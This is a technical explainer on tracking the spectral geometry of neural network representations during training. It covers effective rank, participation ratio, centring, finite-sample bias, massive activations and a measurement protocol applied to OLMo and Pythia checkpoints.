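# Tracking representational geometry and information geometry during neural network training

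## What is tracked, and what "compression" can mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes these parameters in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The network computes in layers, and each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations, which is that layer's representation of the input. If a layer has 4,096 units, each representation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a few thousand inputs produce a cloud of points. Representational geometry is the study of the cloud's shape, including how far it spreads, in how many directions, and whether it forms clumps. In information geometry, a related subject, the points are probability distributions, and the distance between two of them depends on how easily one could distinguish them using samples. To track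 either geometry during training, researchers save copies of the network's parameters, called checkpoints, and run each checkpoint on the same fixed inputs, called the probe set.

Representations can change shape during training in ways that the loss curve does not show. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured publicly released checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Its loss fell almost steadily, while a count of the directions that its last-layer representations occupied fell, rose and fell again. Li and colleagues named these three phases warmup, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking.

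Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, want to know when such changes happen, because a structure is easier to explain and influence while it is forming. For example, a developer who sees an unwanted behaviour taking shape can still change the training data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to induction heads, which form abruptly early in training and continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it last time. They also cite work in which a smooth average loss hid sudden gains in particular skills. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the search for such changes as a separate research programme called developmental interpretability. Geometric measures suit this search because they don't require guessing in advance which mechanism to look for, but a change in the shape of the cloud doesn't identify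 a mechanism either.

### From activations to a spectrum

The activation matrix contains the representations of the probe set, with one row per input and one column per feature. Li and colleagues used one row per text, containing the last layer's activations at the text's final token (a word or piece of a word).

The next step is centring, which means subtracting each column's average from that column so that the cloud sits around the origin. Without centring, the cloud's offset from the origin is counted as spread and can dominate the result. For example, a round cloud with variance 1 in each of four directions should have a participation ratio (a count of directions, defined below) of 4. If its centre is 10 units from the origin and the data are not centred, the four variances come out as 101, 1, 1 and 1, and the participation ratio is 1.06. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial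 Hivemind?* (2026), which compares the variety of language models' outputs, reports smaller changes in its dimension counts without centring because the mean direction dominates the spectrum.

Covariance describes how two features vary together. It is the average, over inputs, of the product of their centred values. It is positive if the features tend to rise together and zero if they have no linear relation. The covariance matrix contains the covariance of every pair of features, with each feature's own variance on the diagonal. If $H$ is the centred activation matrix and $n$ is the number of inputs, the covariance matrix is $H^{\top}H/n$.

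The variances of individual features are a poor guide to the cloud's shape, because two features may carry the same variation. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix avoid this problem. With two correlated features, the cloud looks like a tilted oval. The matrix's eigenvectors point along the oval's long and short axes, and its eigenvalues are the variances along those axes. With $d$ features there are $d$ perpendicular axes, and the $d$ eigenvalues form the covariance spectrum. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, pictures the covariance matrix as an ellipsoid and divides it by its total variance to remove the overall size and keep only the shape.

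Singular values are also common in this literature. The singular values of the centred activation matrix are the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, up to a constant factor, so an eigenvalue is a variance and a singular value is proportional to a standard deviation. Using one instead of the other changes the reported dimension considerably.

### Two counts of the directions in use

The plain rank of a matrix counts every direction with nonzero variance, however small. In real activations, nearly every direction has some variance, so the rank hardly changes during training. A more useful count gives less weight to directions with less variance.

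Entropy supplies one. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them, and the resulting shares $p_i$ add up to one, like probabilities. Their entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. It is zero if a single direction has all the variance, and $\ln k$ if $k$ directions share it equally. Taking the exponential turns $\ln k$ back into $k$, and the result is the effective rank:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

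Del Giudice (2020) notes in *Effective Dimensionality* that ecologists have long used the same formula to compute an effective number of species, with species' shares of a population in place of shares of variance. Roy and Vetterli (2007) introduced the name "effective rank" in *The Effective Rank* and proved that the value always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. In their example of a four-by-four matrix, the rank stays at four as the correlation between the variables grows, while the effective rank falls towards one.

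The participation ratio is the other common count:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. It too equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. If one of the $k$ then shrinks a little, the ratio slips to somewhere between $k-1$ and $k$, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of the rank. Squaring gives large eigenvalues extra weight, so for an uneven spectrum the participation ratio is lower than the effective rank computed from the same eigenvalues.

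The effective rank and the participation ratio can differ widely. Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and a thousand others are 0.1 each, so that the long tail holds half the variance. The effective rank is then about 63 and the participation ratio about 4. Both are valid, but the effective rank responds to the tail, while the participation ratio mostly reflects the few directions with the most variance. Li and colleagues found heavy tails of small eigenvalues in language model activations, so the choice of measure matters there.

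Neither count describes a shape directly. Del Giudice draws a series of ellipsoids in three dimensions, and the one with an effective dimension of exactly 2 looks less like a flat disc than its neighbour at 2.5. The effective dimension is the number of equally strong directions that would give the same entropy.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has four uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, so its covariance eigenvalues are (1, 1, 1, 1). Later in training, the first feature has grown by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, which raises its variance to 5, while the others are unchanged. The eigenvalues are now (5, 1, 1, 1).

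For covariance eigenvalues of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the shares of variance are 5/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8. Their entropy is about 1.07, and the exponential of the entropy is about 2.93. The singular values are $\sqrt{5}$, 1, 1 and 1, which are much more even, so the same formula gives a higher value of 3.71. The participation ratio of the eigenvalues is $8^2/(25+1+1+1) = 64/28$, or about 2.29.

| Count | Eigenvalues (1, 1, 1, 1) | Eigenvalues (5, 1, 1, 1) | Fall |
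|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 4 | 2.93 | 27% |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 4 | 3.71 | 7% |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 2.29 | 43% |

The same change in one layer is a drop of 7%, 27% or 43%, depending on the formula. Two of the three formulas have been published under the same name, RankMe. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed the effective rank as a label-free check on image encoders. It normalises the singular values, as Roy and Vetterli did, and its formula has no centring step. Li and colleagues cite that paper and keep the name, but they normalise the eigenvalues of a centred covariance matrix. Both conventions are in current use. *PEIRA* (2026), on self-supervised image models, leaves the singular values unsquared, while *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) centres the matrix and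 squares them. Readers therefore can't compare RankMe values from different papers without first checking the formulas.

All three counts have fallen, even though one direction has gained variance and none has lost any. The counts depend only on the proportions of the spectrum, so they are the same for (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), in which three directions have shrunk and none has grown. Anyone who reports a falling effective rank should also report the total variance, which is 8 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

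The layer has not lost any information about its inputs either. The change multiplies the first feature by $\sqrt{5}$, so dividing that feature by $\sqrt{5}$ recovers the old activations from the new ones.

### Representations, outputs and parameters

Suppose the four features in the example are rectified linear units, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and output zero otherwise. Training could produce the stretch by multiplying the first unit's incoming weights and bias by $\sqrt{5}$. If it also divides the unit's outgoing weights by $\sqrt{5}$, the next layer receives the same input as before. This changes the parameters and the shape of the representation, but the network still computes the same function.

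A researcher therefore has to say which of these a measurement describes. The geometry of representations concerns the cloud of activations at a chosen layer, and it depends on the coordinates the network uses. Krishnagopal points out that her covariance measure is unaffected by rotating the activations but changes under other invertible transformations, so she interprets it as geometry in the network's own training coordinates.

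The geometry of output distributions concerns what the network predicts. A classifier assigns a probability to each class and a language model assigns one to each possible next token, so each checkpoint defines a family of probability distributions, one for each input. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) tracks image classifiers through the space of predictions and finds that networks with very different architectures and training methods move along the same low-dimensional surface. "Low-dimensional" describes the set of paths these networks take during training, so the activations inside any one network could still have a high effective rank.

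The geometry of parameters concerns the weights themselves, and ordinary distance between weights is a poor measure of how much the network's behavior changes. The rescaled unit has moved a long way in parameter space with no effect, while a much smaller step elsewhere might ruin the network. Fisher information corrects for this by measuring a step in the parameters by its effect on the output distribution. For a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$, the Fisher information is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 at $\theta = 0.99$. Distance scales with the square root of the Fisher information, so a tiny shift in $\theta$ counts for about five times as much near 0.99 as near 0.5. This fits the intuition that going from one tail in a hundred to one in a thousand is a bigger change than going from 50% to 50.9% heads.

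With many parameters, the Fisher information becomes a matrix. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) derives it from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. For a small parameter change $\delta$, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix, and the distance is the square root of twice the divergence. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) applies this to neural networks, which have a Fisher matrix because they define a distribution over outputs given inputs. This matrix gives a length of zero in the direction that rescales the rectified linear unit, because the rescaling doesn't change the network's outputs.

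A measure's name does not reliably show which of these geometries it describes. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) computes the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn a language model's final representation into a score for each token. This rank is a property of the parameters, not of the representations. It was also a weak guide to quality, since many of the poorer models had a high effective rank. Krishnagopal computes a quantum Fisher information that measures how strongly the covariance of a representation responds to changes in the input. It does not involve output probabilities or, in its basic form, changes in the parameters.

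### Five things that "compression" can mean

Papers on training dynamics use "compression" for at least five different changes. These changes can happen together, but the (5, 1, 1, 1) example shows how easily one can happen without another.

One meaning of "compression" is that variance concentrates in fewer directions, so the effective rank or participation ratio falls. The example fits this meaning, as does the compression-seeking stretch that Li and colleagues describe. *Logic Before Language* (2026) also reports compression in this sense, as a "compact" organisation in language models trained on formal derivations before text. Some authors use the word for changes across layers rather than over training. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that the effective rank falls in the middle layers of finished models and rises again in the late layers. This kind of result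 describes one checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether the rank rose or fell during training.

Compression can also mean a fall in intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface that the cloud occupies. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, illustrate this with a ring. Its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single angle locates any point on it, but a flat ring spans two linear dimensions and a warped one spans three or more. Effective rank measures linear dimension, so it is 2 for points spread evenly around a flat circle.

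Intrinsic dimension and effective rank can each change while the other stays the same. If points spread evenly over a disc all move out to its rim, their intrinsic dimension falls from 2 to 1 while their effective rank stays at 2. In the (5, 1, 1, 1) example, the effective rank drops but the intrinsic dimension stays at 4 if the original cloud fills four dimensions, because the stretched cloud fills them too. Del Giudice concludes that the effective dimension may be larger than, smaller than or equal to the intrinsic dimension, and that it is a mistake to treat the effective dimension as a rough estimate of the intrinsic one.

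In a third usage, compression means that representations of inputs with the same label draw together relative to the distance between classes. Measuring this requires the labels, because the eigenvalues alone do not determine whether it has happened. Suppose that nearly all the variance in the first direction comes from the difference between two class averages, and that the other three directions hold variation within the classes. The stretch then changes the ratio of within-class to between-class variance from about 3 to 1 to about 3 to 5, so the classes become relatively much tighter. If instead the second direction separates the classes and the other three hold variation within them, the ratio rises from about 3 to 1 to about 7 to 1, and the classes become looser. The spectrum and the fall in effective rank are the same in both cases.

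Compression can also mean a loss of mutual information with the input. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With eight equally likely inputs, there are three bits of uncertainty. A representation that reveals only which half of the list the input came from removes one bit, so its mutual information with the input is one bit. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted each layer as a point in the information plane, where the horizontal coordinate is the layer's mutual information with the input and the vertical coordinate is its mutual information with the label. A layer moves up as it learns to predict the label and left as it discards details of the input. They reported that most of training consists of the leftward movement, which other researchers have since disputed.

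Invertible transformations can change covariance, but they do not change mutual information. The stretch in the example is invertible, so it involves no compression in this second sense. Most networks could hardly compress in this sense at all. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, explains that when a network has no randomness and its inputs vary continuously, the true mutual information between input and layer is infinite for many common activation functions. If we instead treat a finite dataset as the whole population, the mutual information stays at the logarithm of the number of inputs as long as no two inputs share a representation.

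Researchers plot estimates, which do change when features are rescaled. A common method divides each activation's range into bins and counts how many points land in each combination of bins. With fine bins and plenty of data, stretching one feature by $\sqrt{5}$ while keeping the bins fixed raises the estimate by about 1.16 bits, because the points spread over more bins. The layer has then expanded by this measure but compressed by effective rank. If the spectrum instead becomes (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), three features shrink by $\sqrt{5}$ and the estimate falls by about 3.5 bits, although the effective rank is again 2.93. Geiger therefore separates compression in the strict information-theoretic sense from geometric compression, in which the cloud shrinks or clusters, and argues that the plots often show the geometric kind. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had reached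 a similar view by experiment, tracing the measured compression to the clustering of inputs from the same class.

The last meaning of "compression" concerns the network's parameters rather than its activations. A solution is degenerate if the parameters can move in many directions with almost no effect on the loss. Such a network is simpler in the sense that its parameters can be specified with less precision. The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of parameters with nearly the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. A lower coefficient means more degeneracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the coefficient as a sign of effective complexity that can distinguish two models with the same training loss.

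The rescaled unit is a small example of degeneracy, since multiplying its incoming weights by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. This degeneracy exists both before and after the rescaling. The rescaling multiplies every volume of good parameters by the same constant, so those volumes shrink at the same rate at both points. The rescaling lowers the layer's effective rank from 4 to 2.93 but does not change the local learning coefficient.

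## Choosing the checkpoints, inputs, layers and sample size

Every spectral measure is computed from an activation matrix. To build that matrix, a researcher chooses which checkpoints to load, which texts to run through them, which tokens and layer to read, and how many inputs to use. Some of these choices change the result more than the choice of formula does.

### Checkpoints

Training a large language model only to study it is expensive, so most researchers use models whose developers published the checkpoints. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 such models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step updates the parameters once, using about 2.1 million tokens. The order of the training data is fixed for every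 model, and a public tool reproduces every batch, so a researcher can look up which data a model had been trained on by any checkpoint.

Half of the Pythia models were trained on a version of the data without near-duplicates. That version has 207 billion tokens and training uses 300 billion, so these models begin a second pass near step 99,000. A change in geometry around that point could come from the repetition.

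The other common source is OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 public checkpoints for one 16-layer OLMo model, at most 1,000 steps apart. They cover a long pretraining stage and a shorter "mid-training" stage in three parts, and the changes in the model's embeddings were clearer in mid-training. A curve that spans both stages therefore mixes the effect of more training with the effect of a different stage. Step sizes also differ between suites, so tokens make a better common axis. OLMo 2 7B processes about four trillion tokens in roughly 929,000 steps, which makes each step about twice as large as a Pythia step.

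Few studies measure every checkpoint. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses OLMo 2 7B checkpoints at steps that double from 1,000 to 512,000, with extra checkpoints near the end. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about 20 checkpoints per model from at most the first trillion tokens of training, at even intervals that it reports as roughly 20 billion tokens. Even spacing works for ordering skills that appear over hundreds of billions of tokens, but it can miss early changes completely. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Pythia's unembedding matrix reorganises between about step 512 and step 1,600. If Pythia were sampled every 20 billion tokens, the first checkpoint after the start would fall near step 9,500. Even the full Pythia suite has only the checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 to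 cover that window.

Doubling the interval between checkpoints is the better default, although it stretches out early training in plots. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000, steps 1,000 to 10,000 take up almost a fifth of the width but cover only 6% of the training. Sparse checkpoints also underestimate the length of a curved path, because the length is measured along straight lines between them.

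### The learning-rate schedule

The learning rate sets the size of each parameter update. Developers usually raise it from near zero during a warmup and then lower it for the rest of the run, so early and late checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as in amount of training. The first of the three phases that Li and colleagues describe, in which the effective rank collapses, coincides with the warmup. Public checkpoints alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the collapse is caused by learning language or by the rising learning rate.

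Experiments that change the schedule can separate the two. He et al. trained small models from the same initial parameters on the same data in the same order, and varied only the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. A higher rate made that matrix develop earlier but had little effect on the final loss. An optimiser setting can therefore change when a transition happens without much change in the loss.

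In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) forked a training run by resuming it under several settings from one checkpoint, when the typical size of the activations was about to peak. The size fell by 11% with a constant learning rate and by 18% with the usual falling rate. It kept rising without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. So weight decay caused the decline, and the learning-rate schedule only made it steeper. A plot of size against learning rate would not have shown this.

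The schedule also makes a mid-run checkpoint different from a finished model. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models trained for a full schedule of 20 or 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints consistently did worse on both general tasks and mathematics.

### The probe set

All checkpoints should process the same inputs, because otherwise a change in the spectrum may come from different texts rather than from training. The inputs should also be new to the model, because a network may represent memorised texts differently from unfamiliar ones, and it memorises more texts as training continues. McClendon and colleagues use 24 validation sequences of 512 tokens for every checkpoint of the models they trained. Li and colleagues use 15,000 texts of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. FineWeb comes from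 Common Crawl, a public archive that also supplies much of the text on which language models train, so a model may have trained on some of these texts. For Pythia, the batch tool can be used to check whether it has.

The probe set also determines which variation is measured. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* measures the dimensionality of Llama 3's representations of translated sentences, one language at a time, and averages the results over nine languages. Pooling the languages would have added directions that reflect differences between them.

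### Tokens

A model produces one representation for each token in a text, and the researcher has to reduce them to one row or keep them all. Li and colleagues use the final token. In a model that reads from left to right, this token is the only one whose representation can depend on the whole text, and at the last layer that representation directly determines the next-token prediction. But if a length limit cuts the text off, the final token is an arbitrary word, and much of the cloud's spread reflects which word that is.

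Averaging over tokens suppresses that variation. Suppose each token's representation is the sum of a part common to the whole text, with variance 1 in 10 directions, and a part specific to the token, with variance 1 in 990 other directions. The final tokens then have a participation ratio of 1,000. If the specific parts are independent, averaging 500 tokens divides their variance by 500 and leaves the common part unchanged, so the participation ratio drops to about 14. Real tokens are correlated, so the difference will usually be smaller. Still, curves from averages and from final tokens can differ in shape as well as height. Li and colleagues found that their phases were stable when they changed the sample count, text length, dataset and layer, but they don't list averaging among those changes.

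Using each token as a row gives far more rows, but they are not independent because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Half a million tokens from a thousand texts may carry little more information about the spectrum than a few thousand independent rows.

### Layers, normalisation and centring

Li and colleagues report the same three phases in intermediate layers as in the last one, which supports using the last layer to follow a single model. Comparing middle layers between models is riskier. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) counted the principal directions needed to explain a fixed share of the variance. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count falls sharply in the middle layers and recovers at the very end of the network, while in OLMo 2 and Llama it declines gradually. Pythia and OLMo 2, the two main public suites, therefore differ in their middle layers,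 for a reason discussed below under massive activations.

Some authors summarize all the layers with one number. *Representations Have Trajectories* (Gowda and Mittal, 2026) mainly tracks the lowest rank found in any layer of small synthetic networks. This catches a bottleneck in any layer, but the lowest value can come from different layers at different checkpoints, so a smooth curve may not describe any one layer.

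At the last layer, researchers must also choose whether to measure the state before or after normalisation. Most current language models normalise the final representation before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. They divide the vector by its typical size and multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, called the gain. He and colleagues use the state after this step, which is the natural choice for studying predictions. The state before it shows what the layers have accumulated. The two states have different spectra because the division gives every input's vector about the same length and the gains rescale the coordinates. The gains also change during training, so the spectrum after normalisation can change even if the state before it doesn't. The choice is easy to miss because some libraries return the last layer's state after normalisation and all the others before it.

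Normalisation does not replace centring. Pythia's normalisation subtracts each input's average over its coordinates, whereas centring subtracts each coordinate's average over the inputs. The finite-samples paper shows that the two operations in general give different dimensions, and recommends centring over inputs when studying how a network represents a set of inputs.

Gowda and Mittal's formulas don't centre the activations. This matters because many of their networks use rectified linear units, whose outputs are never negative. If the input to each unit is standard normal, the squared mean of its output is $1/\pi$ of its mean square, so the direction of the layer's mean holds at least $1/\pi$ of the uncentred total. Their main measure, the stable rank, is the total divided by the largest eigenvalue. In that case, without centring, it cannot exceed $\pi$, about 3.1, however wide the layer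 is. Some of the low ranks in such networks may therefore reflect the nonzero mean of the activations.

### Repeated runs

Two runs with the same recipe differ in their random initial parameters and usually in the order of their data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with about 7,000 new checkpoints. Most runs agreed closely. At every size, the shift in the subspaces that carry linguistic information followed much the same pattern, rising until about step 1,000, levelling off until about step 10,000 and then declining. But two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers with spikes in their loss, so a single run of that size may not be representative.

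Gowda and Mittal repeated a grid of 2,268 configurations with three random seeds. Each time, between 41% and 43% of the networks stayed collapsed onto a single direction. This is good evidence that the share doesn't depend much on the seed, but it doesn't show that any given configuration ends up the same way each time.

Most results on larger models come from one training run per size. Error bars from resampling the probe set show the uncertainty about that run but don't measure how much results vary between runs.

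### How many inputs

With too few inputs, spectral measures underestimate the dimension. The reason is easiest to see for isotropic data, which have the same variance in every direction. Take $M$ independent inputs with $d$ uncorrelated Gaussian features of mean zero and variance 1, so that the true participation ratio is $d$. The sum of the measured eigenvalues is close to $d$, so the numerator of the participation ratio is about $d^2$. The denominator, the sum of squared eigenvalues, is an average over all pairs of inputs:

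$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{a,b}(x_a\cdot x_b)^2.$$

For two different inputs, the squared product is $d$ on average. But the sum also pairs each input with itself, and there the squared product is about $d^2$. There are $M$ such terms among the $M^2$, so they add about $d^2/M$:

$$\text{measured participation ratio} \approx \frac{d^2}{d + d^2/M} = \frac{dM}{d+M}.$$

One over the measured dimension is $1/d + 1/M$, where $d$ is the true dimension and $M$ is the number of inputs, so the smaller of $d$ and $M$ has the larger effect on the result. A layer with 1,000 true dimensions, measured on 1,000 inputs, therefore has a measured dimension of 500.

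| True dimension | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 | 909 |
| 4,000 | 98 | 800 | 2,857 |

With 100 inputs, a fortyfold increase in the true dimension only about doubles the measured value. A small probe set can therefore hide much of a real increase in dimension during training, and entropy estimates saturate in a similar way. Effective rank is also underestimated, but less severely. For isotropic data with $d$ dimensions and $M \ge d$ inputs, the estimate is about $d\,e^{-d/2M}$, which is 607 when both are 1,000.

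*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives a more general version of the formula, in which $d$ becomes the true participation ratio, and also covers representations of unequal length. If a few inputs have much longer representations than the rest, they dominate the sums, and $M$ shrinks to an effective number of inputs. For example, with a true dimension of 100 and 1,000 inputs whose representations have equal length, the measured dimension is 91. If the lengths become so uneven that the effective number of inputs falls to 100, the measured dimension falls to 50. During training, this would look like compression even though the true dimension had not changed.

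The paper's remedy is to leave out the self-pairs. For data with mean zero, the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{\text{average of } |x_a|^2|x_b|^2 \text{ over } a\neq b}{\text{average of } (x_a\cdot x_b)^2 \text{ over } a\neq b}.$$

In the isotropic example, the numerator averages $d^2$ and the denominator averages $d$, whatever the number of inputs. The full version also accounts for the unknown mean by adding terms that use three or four different inputs at a time. It can also correct for recording only some of the neurons, a standard problem in brain research. In an artificial network every unit is available, so correcting for the limited number of inputs is enough.

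The tests are convincing for the participation ratio. On simulated noisy data with 50 true dimensions, the full estimator stayed near 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. On four sets of brain recordings, from mice, macaques and humans, it changed the least as the researchers discarded data. The Llama 3 test used 483 sentences per language and layers of 4,096 units. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low in every layer, although it still rose towards the middle layers and fell after them. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers.

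A small bias remains because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. The method also assumes independent inputs, so it doesn't fix estimates from a matrix of neighbouring tokens, and it does not correct the effective rank. If the effective rank drops noticeably when measured again on half the inputs, the probe set is too small.

### Massive activations

A few activation coordinates in a trained language model can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. These massive activations occur mainly at one token, usually the first, and hardly vary with the input. They can dominate a spectrum. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Li and Subramani saw the dimension collapse, the largest activations reach about 8,000, compared with around 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B, which shows no such collapse.

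Massive activations occur together with attention sinks. Each attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, has to distribute a total weight of one over the tokens it can read. If none of them is useful, most of the weight goes to an uninformative token, such as the first, which becomes the attention sink. That token then collects gradients from all the later positions that attend to it. Normalisation divides these gradients by the size of the token's representation, so a large representation weakens them, and training therefore favours one.

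McClendon and colleagues followed the process in models they trained themselves and in Pythia. Chance determines which coordinates grow, and three runs of Pythia-410M had no coordinate in common among their top three. In one small model the largest coordinate changed from number 221 to 308 and then to 207 before settling by about step 5,000. The coordinates grow until weight decay balances the optimiser's updates. Stronger decay lowers the peak, by about half if the decay is four times as strong. Afterwards the largest coordinates become larger relative to the others. In Pythia-410M, the top three went from 55% of the squared length of the sink token's representation at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. A probe that includes this token could show a large late compression even if the other tokens changed very little.

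Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, and one of them grows to variance 1,000. That coordinate then holds half the total variance. The spectrum has almost the same shape as the long-tailed example in the previous section, so the participation ratio and the effective rank computed from eigenvalues match the values there.

| Count | All variances 1 | One variance raised to 1,000 |
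|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 1,000 | 63 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 1,000 | 927 |

Stable rank reacts most strongly because it divides the total variance by the variance of the largest direction. Gowda and Mittal use it to detect a single dominant direction, and they report effective rank with it to detect whether a tail of other directions survives. They count a stable rank of 1.5 or less as collapsed. If the large coordinate in the example reached variance 2,000, the layer would meet that criterion, although its effective rank by their formula would still be about 890. They classify a network as destructively collapsed only if both measures are close to one.

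The earlier choices determine whether a massive activation affects the spectrum. If its value were exactly the same for every input, centring would remove it. Using only final tokens usually avoids the attention sink, but punctuation can also act as a sink, so texts that end in a full stop may bring the massive activation back. Using all tokens as rows is the worst case. If one token in 512 has the value 8,000 and the others are near zero, that coordinate has a variance of about 125,000. Averaging over tokens is safer if all texts have the same length. With mixed lengths, the same 8,000 adds about 16 to the average of a 512-token text and 31 to that of a 256-token text, so the coordinate varies with text length.

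One remedy is to delete the large coordinates before computing the spectrum. In the example, this restores the participation ratio to 999. However, the result then describes only the rest of the layer, and the deleted coordinates have a function. When McClendon and colleagues disabled the top three together in Pythia-410M, attention to the sink fell. Coordinates chosen at the final checkpoint may also be the wrong ones to delete early in training, and choosing new ones at each checkpoint changes the space being measured. Using a single list of every coordinate that is extreme at any checkpoint avoids both problems within a run, but each seed needs its own list.

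The alternative is to standardise, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This needs no list and returns the example to 1,000, but it also erases real changes. The layer in the previous section whose variances went from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (5, 1, 1, 1) would show no change, and a nearly dead coordinate that contains only noise would count as much as any other. Standardising is therefore a useful check on whether a few coordinates drive a result, but a poor main measurement.

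### A protocol

1. Choose checkpoints at roughly doubling intervals, with extra ones late in training. Record the tokens processed, the learning rate and the data stage for each.
2. Fix one probe set of unseen texts of equal length, and use it for every checkpoint.
3. Read the final real token, not padding. Repeat the analysis with averages over tokens.
4. Measure the last layer before and after the final normalisation, and at least one middle layer.
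5. Centre each coordinate over the inputs at every checkpoint, and report the total variance with the dimension.
6. Repeat with half the inputs, and use the bias-corrected estimator for the participation ratio.
7. Look for coordinates with extreme variance. If there are any, report the curve with and without one fixed list of them.
8. Repeat on several training runs where they exist, and plot each run separately.
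9. Compare the dates of any phases with the learning-rate schedule. If resources allow, resume training from a checkpoint just before the change with a constant learning rate.

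## Measuring how many directions a language model uses during training

The claim that pretraining passes through geometric phases comes mainly from Li and colleagues, who released their study in September 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS that year. They measured checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. For each checkpoint, they reduced the covariance spectrum of the final-token representations to two numbers, the effective rank and a decay exponent. They estimate that computing these numbers takes about 10,000 texts.

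### The decay exponent

Li and colleagues found that in language models the $i$-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, a power law. The decay exponent $\alpha$, which they write as αReQ, measures how quickly the variance falls off. At $\alpha = 0$ every direction has the same variance. At $\alpha = 1$ the tenth direction has a tenth of the first direction's variance, and at $\alpha = 2$ it has a hundredth. A power law is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on logarithmic axes, so fitting a line to the plotted eigenvalues gives the exponent.

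For a layer with 4,096 features whose eigenvalues follow a power law exactly, the exponent determines the effective rank:

| Decay exponent | Effective rank, from eigenvalues | Effective rank, from singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 431 | 3,140 |
| 1.5 | 21 | 1,630 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 431 |

When the exponent rises from 1 to 1.5, the effective rank falls by 95% if we use eigenvalues, as Li and colleagues do, and by 48% if we use singular values. If the spectrum is not a power law, the two measures can peak at different checkpoints.

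The effective rank depends on the width of the layer, but the exponent does not. With $\alpha = 1$, the effective rank from eigenvalues is 431 for 4,096 features and 182 for 1,024. The exponent is therefore better suited to comparing models of different sizes. Its weakness is that real spectra are straight over only part of their length, so the fitted slope depends on which part one chooses.

### The initial collapse and the learning rate

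In the first phase, the effective rank falls rapidly while the learning rate is still rising. At step 1,000, OLMo 2 7B produces repetitive text that is barely related to its context. In the second phase, the effective rank grows two- to threefold and the exponent falls. In the third phase, the effective rank falls again and the exponent rises. Li and colleagues saw this sequence in both model families and in models below a billion parameters.

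OLMo 2 7B's later checkpoints show further expansion and contraction after the first three phases, and Li and colleagues say longer pretraining may bring more. OLMo 2 7B trained on about 13 times as many tokens as the Pythia models, so finding three phases in Pythia may depend as much on the length of those runs as on anything general about pretraining.

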